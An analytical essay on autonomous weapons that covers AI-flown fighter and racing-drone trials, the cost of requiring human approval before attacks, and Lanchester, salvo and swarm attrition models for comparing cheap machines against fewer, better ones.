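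### Why tighter turns matter less than they used to

An aircraft turns by banking, so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. If the lift is *n* times the aircraft's weight, holding it level uses up one weight's worth, and by Pythagoras' theorem √(*n*² − 1) weights are left to pull it round. Moving in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* takes a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so

*r = v²/(g√(n² − 1))*,

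where *g* here is 9.81 m/s².

An aircraft flying at 250 m/s in a 9 g turn has a turn radius of about 710 metres and needs nine seconds to reverse direction. At 20 g, the radius falls to about 320 metres and the reversal takes four seconds, which would be a large advantage in a gun fight. A pilot limited to 9 g could match the smaller radius by slowing to about 167 m/s, but would then need six seconds to reverse.

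Removing the pilot isn't enough to let a fighter turn at 20 g, though. Suppose a fighter's wing carries 430 kg per square metre and has a maximum lift coefficient of 1.5, both roughly realistic figures. At 250 m/s the wing can produce about 14 g at sea level and only about 8 g at 5,000 metres, where the air is thinner. To reach 20 g, the aircraft would need a much bigger wing and a structure more than twice as strong as a 9 g fighter's. The drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift, so it would be five times as great at 20 g as at 9 g, and the aircraft would lose speed very quickly. Designers of uncrewed jets have mostly not tried to reach 20 g, and the design behind Anduril's YFQ-44A reportedly had the same 9 g limit as a crewed fighter.

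A machine's sensors can fail before its structure does. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a small racing drone whose propellers could produce up to 7 g of thrust. Thrust, vibration and noise together pushed its accelerometer past its measuring limit of 16 g. The drone then misjudged its position, and several flights ended in crashes. The team, from Delft University of Technology, solved the problem by having the software substitute calculated accelerations whenever the readings became implausible.

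Missiles have made tight turns less useful for an attacker. To fire a gun, a pilot has to point the whole aircraft at the enemy. A modern short-range missile can turn after launch towards a target that the pilot has only looked at through a helmet sight, and a longer-range one can hit an aircraft that the pilot never sees. Hard turns still help the target. By a common rule of thumb, a missile needs about three times its target's acceleration to hit it reliably. That means 27 g against a 9 g target and 60 g against a 20 g target, and most missiles can't manage 60 g. An uncrewed jet might therefore gain more from extra g when dodging than when attacking, though it could also be built cheaply enough that losing it is acceptable.

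### Software against fighter pilots

The most famous contest between software and a fighter pilot took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a tournament of simulated F-16 dogfights, in which g tolerance played no part. Eight teams entered programs they had trained for less than a year. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

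The pilot, call sign "Banger", pulled up to 9 g (The Next Web, 2020), but only in a simulator, which puts no strain on the heart. The program also kept within the F-16's limits, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, so it won by flying the same aircraft better. Benjamin Bell, a Heron engineer quoted in Aviation Today (2020), said the program adjusted the controls about 10 times a second, while most competitors seemed to do so about 50 times. Bell thought the lower rate made it fly more smoothly and forced it to be sure of a shot for the next three seconds.

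The contest left out most of modern air combat. The aircraft had only guns and fought one against one, and the program knew the exact position and motion of both, which no real sensor can provide.

DARPA and the Air Force next put such software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. It first flew under AI control against simulated opponents, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged that it behaved somewhat differently from the simulations. Later in 2023 it flew against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not report who won,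 so the flights are much better evidence of safe flying than of fighting ability. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that by May 2024 the Air Force trusted the software enough to let it fly Frank Kendall, the service's civilian head, in pursuit of another jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

Since 2025, tests have come closer to how fighters would fight at distances where the pilots can't see each other. On June 3, 2025, Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E against a crewed Gripen D. It carried out the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reported that the testers varied the distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes switched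 off Centaur's data from outside commanders. In November 2026 Saab, which makes the Gripen, said it had flown its own software after millions of hours of simulated practice, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

The X-62A has also started to use real sensors. In April 2026 it tracked a crewed T-38 jet with an infrared sensor and steered itself into position to attack. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that the test was part of a programme called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but the company doesn't say how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38, a training aircraft, tried to escape.

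By July 2026, AI was flying a standard Air Force F-16 fitted with an add-on kit, with a pilot aboard who could take back control by flipping a switch. James Valpiani, the DARPA manager in charge, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of war (DARPA, 2026). These accounts all come from organisations that built or sponsored the software. None gives a win rate against pilots who were free to use missiles, decoys and jamming, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the software would beat a good pilot in a real fight.

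### Software against racing pilots

Drone racing gives clearer evidence because the results are public and both sides fly the same course. The human pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones from the ground, so neither side has to endure the acceleration.

Kaufmann and colleagues set up a course for Swift with seven gates in a space 30 metres square and 8 metres high. They trained the control software by trial and error in a simulator, then used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's mistakes. Three champion pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against the first pilot, 4 of 7 against the second and 6 of 9 against the third. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. The times are more convincing, since Swift's fastest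 race was half a second quicker than any human's. Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average and took tighter lines through sharp turns.

Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting the opponent and four from hitting a gate. Swift did not adjust to its rival, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It couldn't recover from a crash, while the human pilots sometimes could. Collecting data also required cameras around the room to measure the drone's exact position, and these would not be available in enemy territory.

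The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 supplied identical drones with one camera each and banned outside tracking. The Delft team's software, MonoRace, beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best official time for two laps was 16.59 seconds, while the best listed human time was 19.14 seconds. None of its human opponents recorded a finishing time against it. MonoRace didn't record one in the final either, but it still won the title. At least two other teams' drones lost to people in the quarter-finals.

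The network that controlled MonoRace's motors had three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It ran 500 times a second on a small microcontroller, so reacting fast takes very little computing. Finding the gates in the camera's images took a separate and much more powerful processor. According to Bahnam and colleagues, the drone compared these images with a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that it had no preloaded map. Nobody would supply such a map of the targets on a battlefield.

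Going faster also made the drone less reliable. The team's most cautious version completed 88% of 43 flights, while the one that won the contest between AI teams completed five of seven. A human pilot can choose between speed and caution during a race, but the Delft team had to choose before take-off which version to load.

A human pilot won the next round in January 2026, when MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, beat software from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the institute's drone set the fastest lap of the event but hit a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover. Kim told the Khaleej Times that he had been too nervous to breathe while flying. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said that unfamiliar lighting could confuse the drone's camera and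 that turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control.

AI drones had more trouble racing together. In a four-drone race at the same event, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. *On Your Own* (2025) lists racing among several vehicles and tracking position at extreme speed as open problems. An attack by dozens of drones would require solutions to both.

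### The decision cycle and the wait for approval

To fight, a soldier or machine has to observe something, decide what to do about it and act, and then observe the result. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, argued that a side that completes this cycle faster can keep changing the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. (His version, the OODA loop, includes a stage called "orient", in which the observer works out what an observation means.)

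If a person must approve the action, the length of one cycle is

*T = t_observe + t_decide + t_act + t_approve*.

Suppose a human crew takes 8 seconds to spot a target, choose to attack it and fire, while a machine takes 0.1 seconds. The machine is 80 times faster. If it has to wait 5 seconds for approval before firing, the cycle takes 5.1 seconds and the machine is only about 1.6 times faster. Better software could save at most the remaining 0.1 seconds.

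Approval also limits how many machines one operator can handle. If each machine needs a decision every *τ* seconds and each decision takes *a* seconds, an operator can keep up with at most

*k = τ/a*

machines. With one decision per machine every ten minutes and 10 seconds for each, that is 60 machines. But targets don't arrive evenly. If 50 drones all find something at once, the last one waits more than eight minutes, and at 30 m/s it would fly 15 km in that time.

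How much human approval slows a machine depends on what the person approves. Nobody could approve each of MonoRace's 500 motor commands a second, but an operator can choose a target once and leave the flying to the software, so the machine keeps most of its speed. The delay matters most when targets appear only briefly or approach very fast. A missile that skims the sea at 700 m/s and comes over the horizon 25 km away reaches the ship in about 36 seconds. Warships have therefore carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, such as the American Phalanx, since around 1980.

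The main argument for keeping human approval of attacks is that software makes mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing all three people aboard. A person who knows that friendly aircraft are returning may spot an error that the software cannot. The laws of war also require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, which takes judgement about the particular situation. If nobody has to confirm attacks, a fault shared by many machines could cause hundreds of wrong attacks at once. Fast automatic replies might also escalate a crisis before either government understands it.

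The Patriot shootings also weaken this case, because people were operating the system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had perhaps a minute to decide, and they believed the computer when it identified the aircraft as a missile. An operator who has a few seconds and sees only what the software shows will usually agree with it. Human approval is therefore most useful when the operator has time and a separate source of information, but both make approval slower.

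A commander can estimate the effect of requiring human approval for each attack. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong. Operators catch half of the wrong ones, but 15% of the genuine targets escape while they decide, so approval prevents 10 wrongful attacks and 147 proper ones. Most commanders would accept that loss if the 10 would have hit a hospital or friendly troops, but they might not if the targets were all tanks in an empty field or missiles heading for their own ship.

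Military pressure works against requiring human approval. In December 2023 Kendall said that a side with a human in the loop would lose to one without. He was probably thinking of air combat, where the claim is most plausible. Jamming and the shortage of operators add to the pressure. Even a government that prefers to require approval may prepare to drop it in case its enemy does so first.

### Energy, rough ground and hands

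Body fat stores far more energy than batteries do. A kilogram of fat holds about 10 kWh, and a kilogram of lithium-ion battery about 0.25. Muscles waste most of that energy and electric motors waste little, but fat still provides roughly ten times as much useful work per kilogram. A soldier can also refuel from a ration pack. Machines compare just as badly in computing. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the NVIDIA computer that found racing gates for MonoRace uses a similar amount for a much narrower task.

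For machines on the ground, the makers' published figures look like this (the soldier's are typical values):

| | Own weight | Load | Speed | Time before refuelling or recharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier on foot | 80 kg | 45 kg | 5 km/h | A day or more |
| THeMIS tracked robot | 1,630 kg | Up to 1,200 kg | 20 km/h | Up to 15 hours |
| Vision 60 four-legged robot | 51 kg | 10 kg | 11 km/h | About 3 hours |
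| Atlas humanoid (2026 model) | 90 kg | 50 kg | Not published | About 4 hours |

Armed forces have tried weapons on the first two machines. THeMIS, from the Estonian company Milrem, can carry a heavy machine gun or anti-tank missiles. It relies on a diesel generator for endurance, because its batteries alone last about an hour and a half. Tracked robots are the most useful of these machines at present, and Ukraine has used armed ones to hold positions. But they get stuck in deep mud and can't climb a ladder or search a cellar, and hills and buildings block their radio links.

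Legs would solve some of those problems, and humanoids are improving quickly. In April 2025 the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. A year later a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. Both robots ran on a smooth road with support teams alongside, so the races did not test whether humanoids could cross a ploughed field full of wire and shell holes. Atlas works in factories and is not a weapon, but Foundation, an American start-up, wants to sell humanoids to armed forces and reportedly sent two to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Trials of two robots provide little evidence of how a hundred would fight.

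Robot hands are further behind. Soldiers clear jammed rifles in the dark, tie tourniquets on struggling casualties and open all kinds of doors, mostly by touch. At the end of 2025, the best entry in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford-led contest with 50 simulated household tasks, earned about 26% of the available credit. Robots have probably improved since, but real tasks are harder than simulated ones. Until robots can do this work, people will have to reload, repair and rescue the machines, often within range of the enemy.

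Unfamiliar situations cause trouble for every type of machine. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines tested a robot that had learned to detect people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. That test is several years old, and current software would probably be much better at detecting people under a box. Retraining could also have helped the robot detect people somersaulting, but the Marines could have thought of another trick in the meantime.

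## How numbers turn into combat power: the attrition equations

Doubling a fleet of drones can make it twice as strong, four times as strong or hardly any stronger, depending on how the two sides find and shoot at each other. Analysts use attrition equations to work out which. The equations reduce a battle to the sizes of the two forces as they shrink over time, so they are more useful for comparing forces than for predicting who will win a particular battle.

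### Lanchester's linear and square laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known equations in 1914. Suppose that one side has *A* units, each of which puts *α* enemy units out of action per hour, and the other side has *B* units, each of which puts *β* out of action. If everyone can see the enemy and aim at individual targets, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

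*dA/dt = −βB* and *dB/dt = −αA*.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *dA/dB = βB/(αA)*, or *αA dA = βB dB*. Integrating both sides gives

*αA² − βB² = constant*.

If *αA²* is larger than *βB²* at the start, it stays larger until *B* reaches zero, and √(*A*² − (*β/α*)*B*²) of the winner's units survive. Under this square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Numbers count twice because a larger force has more weapons firing and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones until the smaller force is wiped out, about 866 of the 1,000 survive.

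Unaimed fire works differently. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing who is in it hit more people when the wood is more crowded, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

*dA/dt = −βAB* and *dB/dt = −αAB*,

where *α* and *β* are now rates per pair of opposing units. Dividing gives *dA/dB = β/α*, so *αA − βB* stays constant. Strength is effectiveness times plain numbers, which is the linear law, and 500 of the 1,000 soldiers would survive. The same law describes hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, where the rest of the larger force has to wait behind its front rank.

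Catching an enemy divided helps under the square law but not under the linear law. Suppose the 1,000 soldiers meet 1,000 equally good enemies who arrive in two groups of 500. Under the square law, they have 866 left after the first group and 707 after the second. Under the linear law, they have 500 left after the first group and none after the second, the same result as if they had fought all 1,000 enemies at once.

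Fighting with drones can combine aimed and unaimed fire. Pilots in a hidden position aim at guns they can see on video, while the guns shell the woods where the pilots might be. Seymour Deitchman modelled this kind of one-sided concealment for guerrilla ambushes in 1962. If *E* exposed guns face *H* hidden teams, each team destroys *h* guns a day and each gun destroys a share *e* of the hidden teams a day, then

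*dE/dt = −hH* and *dH/dt = −eEH*,

and the sides are evenly matched when *hH = eE²/2*. Suppose that 100 guns together destroy 10% of the hidden teams a day, which makes *e* 0.001, and that each team destroys a gun every two days. Ten teams are then a match for the hundred guns. If the guns could see the teams, and each could also hit one every two days, they would win by the square law and lose only one gun.

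### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 simpler ones

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six colleagues at RAND examine how AI could change four military contests, including quantity versus quality. To estimate how far quality can go, they looked at Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. They estimated that it was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. Under the square law, three times as many P-51Ds as Me 262s would cancel that advantage, because 3² is 9.

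In the study's example, 300 superior autonomous jets, with the same nine-to-one edge, fight 950 simpler aircraft. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the simpler aircraft's is 950² = 902,500, so the simpler aircraft win with √92,500, or about 304, left.

In this battle, the side with the better jets would lose all 300 of them and destroy 646 enemy aircraft, just over two for each jet lost, because each jet starts with more than three enemies shooting at it. ScienceBlog's figure of nine kills per loss applies only while the two sides have equal numbers.

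ScienceBlog also says that the larger force wins "every time", which is too strong. The two sides are equal at 900 simpler aircraft, so the jets win if 51 of the 950 break down or arrive late. If the jets' edge is 11 instead of nine, they win with about 89 left. Under the linear law, their strength is 2,700 against 950, and they win with 194 left. The larger force's win therefore depends on nearly all of its 950 aircraft getting into a position to shoot.

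Real Me 262s often prevented that. On March 18, 1945, 37 of them attacked an American force of 1,221 bombers and 632 escort fighters. By the square law, the escorts alone were about 32 times as strong as the jets, yet the jets shot down 13 aircraft and lost three. The jets were fast enough to attack and leave before most of the escorts could fire at them. The Allies reduced the threat partly by attacking the jets as they took off and landed, a tactic the square law leaves out.

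According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about the best that either side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. An earlier RAND analysis, discussed in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, assumed that American fighters had a 27-to-1 advantage in quality over Chinese ones. Cancelling that advantage would take 5.2 times as many aircraft, yet numbers still decided the result. The Strategist points out that China didn't need to match the quality of the American aircraft, only to get close enough to make up the difference with more aircraft. Its best response depended on the relative cost of improving its aircraft and adding more. Under the square law, 10% more aircraft are worth as much as a 21% improvement in each one.

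### What equal budgets buy

Suppose that two sides spend the same amount, but one buys machines that are *k* times cheaper. It gets *k* times as many, so by the square law it wins if

*k² > Q*,

where *Q* is the enemy's advantage in lethality per machine. Under the linear law, it wins only if *k > Q*.

The RAND team estimates *k* at 4.7, which is the cost of a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter divided by the cost of a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American uncrewed jet. Since 4.7² is about 22, the robotic fighters would beat an equally expensive force of J-20s unless each J-20 was more than 22 times as lethal as a robotic fighter. Under the linear law, the J-20s would win if each was five times as lethal.

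At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters cost as much as 202 J-20s. The larger force in RAND's illustration would therefore cost about a third less than the smaller one if each of the smaller force's 300 jets cost as much as a J-20. But those jets have no pilots either, and might cost less. If each costs less than 3.2 times as much as one of the 950 simpler aircraft, the larger force is more expensive. The ratio also can't be used to work out what either country would save by replacing its own crewed fighters, because it compares an American type of aircraft with a Chinese one.

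According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, a force that chose quantity once had to outspend its opponent to overcome better aircraft. The RAND team thinks autonomy could reverse this by saving money on cockpits, pilot training and peacetime flying. A decade earlier, CNAS's *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015) argued that uncrewed systems could reverse the long rise in platform prices, and suggested that the United States might outnumber its opponent in the next conflict.

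Purchase prices make this look easier than it is, because every aircraft also needs fuel, people and somewhere to land. Suppose a simple fighter costs $20 million and a superior one $94 million, the same ratio of 4.7, and each also needs $20 million of support. The full costs are then $40 million and $114 million, so *k* falls to 2.85. Its square is about 8, which is no longer enough to overcome an edge of nine. An aircraft that takes off without a runway and needs little maintenance would keep the ratio higher. In a summary published by Homeland Security News Wire, the RAND team recommends research on uncrewed fighters that don't need runways. The team limits the advantage of cheap systems to "some applications" and expects the most advanced weapons to keep important roles.

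A more direct objection is that air forces could spend the money on something else. Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026) quotes an assessment that most configurations produce a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money and people on more weapons and decoys for piloted jets. The square law shows why decoys might be good value. If each of RAND's 300 superior jets had one decoy that the enemy couldn't tell from the real thing, half of the enemy's shots would be wasted. That would double the jets' edge to 18, and they would beat the 950 aircraft with about 200 left. The side with the cheaper aircraft can buy decoys too, so whether they are worth their price depends on how convincing they are and which side has the better sensors.

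The equal-budget calculation also assumes that only one side switches to cheap machines. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies the Red Queen effect, in which competitors must keep improving just to hold their relative position. If both air forces buy the same robotic fighters, *k* returns to one and the advantage goes to whichever can afford more of them. The article also applies Jevons's paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when they can use it more efficiently. An army that halves the cost of destroying a truck may attack four times as many trucks and spend twice as much.

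### Salvos and the point where a defence fails

Lanchester's units keep shooting until an enemy hits them. An attack drone explodes once, and dozens may arrive within minutes. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed the salvo model for ships that fight with missiles in this way. If the attacker fires *S* accurate shots at *N* ships, each ship can intercept *y* of them, and *w* hits put a ship out of action, then

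*ships lost = (S − yN)/w*,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of *N*.

Three ships that can each intercept 16 drones can stop 48 between them. If two hits sink a ship, 48 drones achieve nothing, 50 sink one ship and 54 sink all three. At the reported price of LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, the last six drones would cost $210,000. (Two drones of that size would be more likely to disable a large warship than to sink it, but for the rest of the battle the effect would be much the same.)

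Real defences fail less abruptly, because interception is partly luck. If each of the 48 interception attempts had a 90% chance of success, about five drones would get through on average. That is enough to sink two ships, though the drones might all hit the same one. A few more interceptors than the formula requires would therefore be a sensible precaution.

An attack that the ships defeat can still weaken them. If they had only 48 interceptors and used them all on the first wave, the next six drones could sink all three. The first wave could be decoys without warheads, if the defenders could not tell them from armed drones. So a defender has to count the interceptors it has in stock as well as the number it can fire at once.

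The side that strikes first has a large advantage in this model. Suppose two identical fleets of three ships meet, each with the same defences as before and 18 missiles per ship. Whichever fleet fires first launches 54 missiles and sinks the other before it can reply. If both fire at the same moment, both lose all their ships. In a crisis, the advantage of striking first gives both commanders a reason not to wait. In Lanchester's equations, equal sides gain no such advantage by firing a few minutes earlier.

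Spreading the ships out helps if the enemy has to search for them. An attacker who has found only one ship and sends 54 drones at it wastes 36 of them, and the other two ships survive. But ships that are far apart can't defend each other, so 18 drones can sink a lone ship, even though three ships together can stop 48. A commander should therefore disperse the fleet when the enemy has enough drones to overwhelm the whole group or will probably struggle to find the separate ships. If the enemy has 40 drones and can find every ship, the ships are safer together. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that cheap drones challenge the traditional principle of concentrating forces. The same calculation applies on land to air-defence batteries and fuel depots.

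Numbers are hard to offset here too. A fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships that can each fire twice as many missiles, intercept twice as many and survive twice as many hits as each enemy ship if it is to lose the same fraction of its force as the enemy. Doubling only one of the three isn't enough.

### Simulated battles between swarms

Neither Lanchester's basic equations nor Hughes's track where each unit goes. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles using the position and speed of every drone. A red swarm flies at a valuable target, and a blue swarm takes off from the target to intercept the red one. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy, and the chance of a kill falls with distance. Red drones steer around blue ones, while blue drones head for the middle of the red swarm.

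That difference in steering can give red a large advantage. In one battle of 40 against 40 with identical weapons, the red drones spread out and flew around the blue defenders, which had to turn and chase them. Red destroyed every blue drone and then the target.

Clark and colleagues ran battles with 50 to 100 attackers and 30 to 400 defenders, and varied the rate of fire and range of the weapons. They could describe most of the results with one quantity, the effective size of the attacking swarm:

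*N_eff ≈ c × N_a × (λ_a/λ_d)^0.6*.

Here *N_a* is the number of attackers, *λ_a* and *λ_d* are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire, and *c* depends on the ranges of their weapons. Most attackers survive if there are far fewer defenders than *N_eff*, and hardly any do if there are far more. Doubling the number of attackers doubles *N_eff*, while doubling their rate of fire raises it by only about 52%. That increase would be 41% under the square law and 100% under the linear law, so these swarms were closer to the square law.

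The difference is still large enough to change the outcome of RAND's illustration. With an exponent of 0.6, a ninefold edge cancels a numerical advantage of 3.7 to one instead of three to one, so 950 simple aircraft would be too few to beat 300 superior ones. This is not a forecast for air combat, because the simulations were about drone swarms and never tested an edge that large. But the superior jets would win if the exponent rose from 0.5 to only about 0.525, and nobody knows the right exponent for fighter jets that precisely.

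When the defenders' weapon range *R_d* is at least about 0.6 times the attackers' range *R_a*, the simulations fit

*c ≈ 5e^(−1.8R_d/R_a)*.

Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between designs. Suppose that 50 attackers approach with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6, in arbitrary units. One type of defending drone fires twice as fast as the attackers but has a range of only 4. Another matches the attackers in both. Under their rule, the defender needs about twice *N_eff*, which is about 99 drones of the first type or 83 of the second, so the longer-range drone is the better purchase if it costs less than 20% more. The rule may be too optimistic, because on the curve they fitted to the results, at least a fifth of the attackers survive when the defender has twice *N_eff*, and a few could be enough to wreck the target.

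The formula fails when defenders have very short-range weapons. Below a critical range, the attackers' effective size rises by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever the range of their own weapons. Stopping 50 attackers would then take as many defenders as stopping 500 or even 5,000 normally would. Clark and colleagues think the cause is probably the distance at which attackers steer away from defenders. A defending drone that can't shoot that far rarely gets a good shot, and adding more drones with the same weapon is a very expensive way to compensate. This seriously weakens the idea that large numbers of cheap drones can always make up for lower quality. A buyer who saves money by choosing shorter-range weapons may fall below the critical range without noticing, because the simulated weapons lose accuracy gradually with distance.

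Clark and colleagues kept the steering distance fixed in their simulations, so they could not say how the critical range changes with it. They also averaged only five battles for each combination of settings, and they say their scaling laws describe the models and still need checking against real drones. A real defender would presumably change tactics after the first defeat and stop flying at the middle of the swarm.

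They also simulated underwater drones that search an area while some of them are lost to mines or breakdowns. If the drones can't share data, the area that a lost drone covered counts as unsearched. The fraction they cover depends on

*N × V × R_s/(λ × area)*,

where *V* is speed, *R_s* is sensor range and *λ* is now the rate at which drones are lost. Halving the loss rate therefore does as much good as doubling the fleet. When neighbours could exchange data and take over each other's areas, they covered much more, and no fixed multiple of the number of drones accounted for the difference. Jamming that stops drones from cooperating could thus cost a fleet more than the loss of a few drones would.

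### When both sides add forces

These comparisons take the size of each force as given, but in an arms race both sides grow. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that growth on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. It calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and discusses invasions, cyberattacks and drone swarms as possible cases.

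Equal growth in drones and interceptors can help the attacker, who can concentrate on one target while the defender has to cover all of them. Suppose a country has ten power stations, each of which takes 50 hits to destroy, and each interceptor stops one drone. The defender doesn't know which station the attacker will choose, so it divides its interceptors equally. With ten drones against ten interceptors, the attacker sends every drone to one station, the single interceptor there stops one, and the station survives the other nine. With 100 drones against 100 interceptors, the ten interceptors at the station stop ten drones and the other 90 destroy it.

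Now suppose that only 200 drones can reach one power station at the same time, because more would collide or the launch sites can't send more. With 1,000 on each side, each station has 100 interceptors, so 100 of the 200 drones still get through. With 2,000 on each side, each station has 200 interceptors and no drones get through. In this invented case, the attack succeeds only when each side has between 56 and 1,500.

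The later advantage for defence depends entirely on the limit of 200. Without it, nine-tenths of the drones would get through however large both forces grew. The outcome therefore depends on whether an attacker runs out of useful ways to concentrate before the defender has covered every target. This is plausible on a short land border, because only so many vehicles fit on the roads while the defender can fill the whole line. It is less plausible for long-range drones, which can approach from many directions and choose among thousands of targets.

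Cyberattacks give a cleaner version of the argument. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any particular flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attackers can use the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which number

*20p(1 − p)*

on average. When both sides search badly and *p* is 0.1, that is 1.8 flaws. At 0.5, it rises to 5. At 0.95, it falls to about one, because the defenders have found and repaired nearly everything. Better search tools for both sides would thus help attackers first and defenders later.

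The RAND team reaches a similar long-run conclusion. According to ScienceBlog, the team argues that AI could help most by writing code with fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network also give attackers a new target. Homeland Security News Wire's summary adds that attackers will always have some ability to get in. The formula leaves out the time between finding a flaw and repairing it everywhere. An armed force that takes six months to update its machines leaves known flaws open in the meantime, so it may stay in the dangerous middle of the curve long after its software could have found every flaw.

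### How well the equations fit real battles

In 1954 J. H. Engel tested the square law on the battle of Iwo Jima, where the Americans landed roughly 73,000 troops against about 21,500 Japanese defenders in 1945. His calculated curve closely matched the daily figures he had for the Americans. His estimates made each Japanese defender about five times as effective as each American, which is believable for soldiers in tunnels and bunkers. But he had no daily figures for Japanese losses. He knew only how many defenders there were at the start and that almost none were left at the end, so the data barely tested the half of the model that describes Japanese losses.

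Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in two much larger battles, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes reported in 2004 that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted either battle particularly well. A third version, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, did no better. Many different exponents fitted about equally well once the researchers adjusted the effectiveness of each side, which explains why earlier studies of the Ardennes had reached different answers. These results give little support to any calculation that depends on whether the exponent is 2 or 1.9, such as the one for 300 aircraft against 950.

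Losses in the Battle of Britain, the air war between the United States and Japan, and the Korean War do not follow the square law, even though air combat should suit it best, because pilots aim at individual aircraft and have no hills to hide behind. This is probably because a large formation rarely fights all at once. Pilots lose sight of each other, run low on fuel and break off after one pass, so most of the additional aircraft never fire. Networked drones that share sensor data might get more of their number into the fight, which would bring them closer to the square law than crewed fighters have been. Nobody has tested this in combat between large fleets.

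The shortage of good data affects many combat models besides Lanchester's. Analysts call this the "base of sand" problem because armed forces build elaborate simulations on very little measured knowledge of how combat works. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, raised the problem again in 2017, and the journal *Phalanx* published a partial rebuttal the following year. A model can still help a planner see which assumptions matter, even if nobody should trust its forecast. The danger is that a planner will adjust *α* and *β* until the model reproduces an old battle, then treat those values as properties of the weapons.

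Terrain and concealment change those values from hour to hour. A tank that is easy to hit on an open road may be almost impossible to find in a village. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how troops use cover matters more than their numbers or technology. The RAND team expects AI to improve hiding as well as finding. ScienceBlog describes the team's idea of "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The team adds that combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, even on a fast computer. An approximate answer is often good enough to aim a weapon, but a faster computer can't recover information that the sensors never collected.

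Command matters because units can waste their shots. If two drones attack every truck when one would do, the fleet is half as effective as it appears. Supply can also limit either side, although the equations assume that units can keep shooting for as long as they survive. If each of RAND's 300 superior jets carries six missiles and half the missiles hit, the jets can destroy at most 900 aircraft before they have to land and rearm, even if none of them are lost.

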